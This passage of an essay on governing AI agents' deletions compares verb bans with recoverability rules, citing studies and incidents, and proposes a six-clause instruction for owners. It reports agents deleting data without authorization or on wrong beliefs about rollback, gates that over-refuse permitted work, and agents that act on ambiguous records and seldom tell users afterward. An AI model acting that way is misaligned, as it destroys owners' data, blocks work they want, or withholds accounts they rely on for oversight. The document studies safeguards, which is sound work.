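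Telling the owner about deletions takes fewer resources than extending the recovery window. If the agent had sent her a list of the eleven messages that evening, she would probably have spotted the contract within a day or two.

Suppose the shop takes 120 orders an hour. Railway backs up the database at 02:00, and at 15:00 the agent deletes the database in a way that leaves the backup intact. The owner restores the backup and the shop works again, but it has lost the 13 hours of orders placed after 02:00, which is 13 × 120 = 1,560 orders.

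A rule that required only a recent backup would have allowed this. The owner's rule forbids it because the content must be recoverable as it stood just before the agent's action. She may be able to rebuild the orders from payment records and confirmation emails, but at two minutes an order that would take 52 hours of work, and her rule allows 15 minutes. If the restoration itself takes two hours, the shop also misses about 240 new orders. No rule about losing content covers those orders, because they never existed as data.

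A fresh backup at 14:55 would have left a gap of five minutes and ten orders. Losing no orders would require the agent to stop new ones before making the backup, or the owner to have a continuous record of changes, such as Railway's point-in-time recovery.

### Steps that add up to a loss

Agents can check every step against the loss rule and still destroy something. Suppose the shop keeps its product photographs in one folder of a cloud drive and an archive copy in another, and the drive empties its trash after 30 days. One agent, told to free up space, sees that the archive copy exists and moves the first folder to the trash. The next day another agent, told to remove duplicates, moves the archive to the trash. Both steps pass because the owner could undo either one with a click at the time, but a month later she has no photographs.

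Recovery time also adds up. If an agent makes 500 small changes and each takes two minutes to undo, each is well within the owner's 15-minute limit, but undoing them all would take more than 16 hours.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that scores plans of several steps. For each tool an agent wants to use, the gate looks for a way to undo the action in a hand-written list and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A plan gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. It therefore blocks a plan to move files to the trash and then empty it, because emptying scores zero. But if every step scores well, so does the plan. Moving either set of photographs to the trash is simple to undo, and the formula doesn't account for each agent's reliance on the copy the other removed.

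The order of the steps also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every correction available afterwards. If an agent destroys the old backups at the start of a migration and copies the data across badly at the end, the backups that could have repaired the error are already gone. Zhai and colleagues suggest designing work so that the irreversible steps come late, when the owner has had more time to change her mind.

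A loss rule therefore has to cover the whole job, including anything that will happen automatically afterward. It also helps if the agent names the copy it is relying on and leaves that copy alone until the owner has checked the result. In S3, she could put a retention lock on the copy, which would also stop other agents from deleting it.

### Whether an agent can follow the loss rule

Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own rollback covered databases, and Sufi changed nearly all the "restorable" labels he reviewed. The existence of an undo command is weak evidence that a change can be undone. SQL, the usual language for databases, has a `ROLLBACK` command that cancels changes, but in one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests the tool made each update final before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to cancel.

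*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle incomplete information before an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match. On tasks of this kind, when the search showed one match but gave the total as two, 23 of 36 older models acted in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only 6 did. Three of the newest models always opened the second record and never acted. But when the search returned the first match with no sign of another, those three acted in at least 93% of runs.

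Zhao and colleagues also prove a simple limit. If everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it will act before asking a question equally often in both. The same must hold for deletions. An agent that can't look up a bucket's versioning setting can't be more careful with the unversioned bucket, however capable it is. The loss rule counts unconfirmed recovery as no recovery, which protects the unversioned bucket but causes needless refusals in the versioned one. Tools that reported the recovery window before each deletion would remove much of the problem.

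Verb rules are easier to audit than loss rules. The owner can search a log for `rm` without knowing anything about backups, and she can have a server refuse named operations. To audit a loss rule, she has to find out what the settings were when the agent acted. POLAR also gives some support to blunt rules. Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks and scored agents from 0 to 1 on how well they completed the tasks. For one small model on airline tasks, the full gate raised the average score by 0.080, and a stripped-down version that refused almost every change raised it by 0.087. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the score doesn't measure prevented harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that judging recoverability worked better than refusing almost every change.

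But searching the log for verbs would have missed the overwritten file, the shortened retention period and the `git reset`. The owner can make the loss rule easier to audit by requiring the agent to write down, before it acts, which copy she could restore, where it is and how long it will be available, so that an auditor has a specific claim to check. Waghmare and Sufi similarly require the log entry to identify any saved copy the agent relies on. A ban on specific verbs still makes sense for operations that are permanent wherever the agent might use them, such as emptying Gmail's trash in a personal account.

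Recovery also takes time, and the work often falls on the wrong person. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings after a deletion that Railway later reversed. The owner's rule limits her work to 15 minutes but doesn't mention her clerk, who would have to type in 1,560 orders. Changing "my work" to "anyone's work" would make the rule cover the clerk too. The agent can only estimate the total time, and its estimate will be least accurate for accidents nobody has practiced recovering from.

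Some owners would object to a deletion even if undoing it took no effort. Lemkin objected, and Yue had told her agent to wait for her decision. Changing the numbers in a loss rule can't meet this objection, because the rule concerns what content is lost, not who authorized the deletion. Kang and colleagues state that their score doesn't measure whether the user authorized the action. In their retail tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. One of the stronger models' average score on these tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A rule based only on recoverability can therefore block actions the owner wants and still allow deletions she would object to.

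Asking her deals with both problems, and there is some evidence that it prevents damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy blocked rollbacks, deletions and similar calls until the agent cited evidence in the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced this over-correction by about 72% across two models. A written rule that demanded such evidence, without a technical block, reduced it by roughly two thirds. That is encouraging for owners who can only write instructions, though the experiment tested responses to false accusations, not routine cleaning.

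Some data shouldn't survive, such as a customer's file after a valid erasure request or a password saved in a shared folder by mistake. A thief could find the password in any copy that an agent keeps for safety. The loss rule lets the agent destroy such data if the owner has told it to, but doesn't require it to find the other copies.

### A combined wording

The two rules can be combined by letting the owner's request decide whether a deletion goes ahead and letting recoverability decide how:

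> 1. Ask me before any deletion I haven't requested. Tell me what would be deleted, who could restore it and until when.
> 2. Count as a deletion anything that hides or destroys content, whatever the command is called. That includes shortening retention, destroying keys and restoring an older copy over newer work. Saving over a file counts unless I can open the earlier version.
> 3. Use a recoverable form of deletion if there is one. If I tell you to erase something for good, erase the copies you can reach and list the ones you can't.
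> 4. Treat a deletion as permanent unless you have confirmed that I can restore what was deleted. Before a permanent deletion, tell me it is permanent and wait for a second yes.
> 5. Judge the whole job, including what will happen later if nobody acts. Leave permanent steps until last, and keep one copy untouched until I have checked the result.
> 6. On the same day, send me a list of everything you set aside, with the date each item expires.

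Under this wording, the agent may remove the delete marker and save over the versioned file without asking, but it must ask before the other eight operations in the table. For trashed mail and the dashboard deletion, asking protects her ability to decide and her access more than her content. The preference for recoverable forms matches a principle Abdelwahab drew from Railway's own features: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

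The main drawback is the interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed ordinary agent runs, and of the 770 that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for permission. Their software also asks about bookings, messages and other actions, so a rule about deletions alone would interrupt less often. Even so, an agent that cleans up files overnight would spend much of the night waiting for answers. An owner who gets the same question twenty times a day may start saying yes without reading it.

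The user's answer can be ambiguous. "Yes, but not the photographs" contains a word of agreement but permits only part of the deletion. POLAR has an optional mode that looks for such a word in the user's recent messages, but Kang and colleagues warn that they haven't validated it, especially for negations in different languages.

Recoverable deletion also takes up storage, which the owner may have to pay for. An agent that treats a deletion as permanent when it doesn't know whether the data can be recovered will refuse or delay some harmless work whenever the documentation is out of date. Requests for erasure will take longer, because the agent has to look for copies and wait for a second answer.

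The list of what the agent set aside helps only if the agent sends it. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the older models a tool for undoing their action, models that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted even though the search had counted a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. An owner who relies on the sixth clause would do better to have ordinary software compile the list from the trash folder and the storage logs.
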